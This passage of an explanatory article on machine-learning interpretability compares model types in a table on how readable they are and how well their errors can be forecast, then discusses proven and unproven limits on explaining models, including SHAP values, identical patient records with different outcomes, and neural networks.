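| A person can work out the output by hand | Yes | Yes, if the list is short | Yes, if there are few curves | No | No, except for tiny networks |
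| Every part has a meaning | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes, if the inputs do | Yes, if the inputs do | No | Only some parts, so far |
| People can read an exact account of the whole model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Which learned relationship will mislead | Good | Good | Good, with the best evidence | Fair, if someone checks the signs and then queries the model | Fair, if someone knows what to look for |
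| Which individual cases will be wrong | Limited to cases affected by a known bad weight | Limited to cases affected by a known bad rule | Limited to cases affected by a known bad curve | Limited to cases affected by a confirmed flaw | Some success where researchers know how the model does the task |
| How the model will act on new kinds of input | Good, if its features can describe them | Good, if its features can describe them | Good, if its features can describe them | Poor without running the model | Some success in controlled experiments |

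The ratings for new inputs are about what the model will do, not about whether it will be right.

Some of these limits are permanent. No design can provide a faithful, stable and complete ranking of features if retraining changes which features matter more. No perfect description of a model can be shorter than the shortest program that computes it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't guarantee the direction of a feature's effect near a particular patient if the model is flexible enough.

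Forecasts of individual errors have a limit that is easier to prove. If two patients have identical records but only one survives, a model that uses only those records must give both the same output. A yes-or-no prediction of survival will therefore be wrong for one of them, and a forecaster with the same records can't tell which. Studying the model more closely won't help, but a new test that distinguishes the patients might.

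Most of the limits on neural networks have not been proved, and no theorem described here shows that a particular network lacks a readable equivalent. Researchers have often found readable models that are about as accurate as networks for noisy tables of data, but not for language, and Suzuki and Wang's hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they won't. Still, the bracket and price experiments showed that researchers can make a successful forecast from a small part of a network's activity when they know what to look for. Finding the right part without that knowledge is still very difficult, but nobody has proved it impossible.
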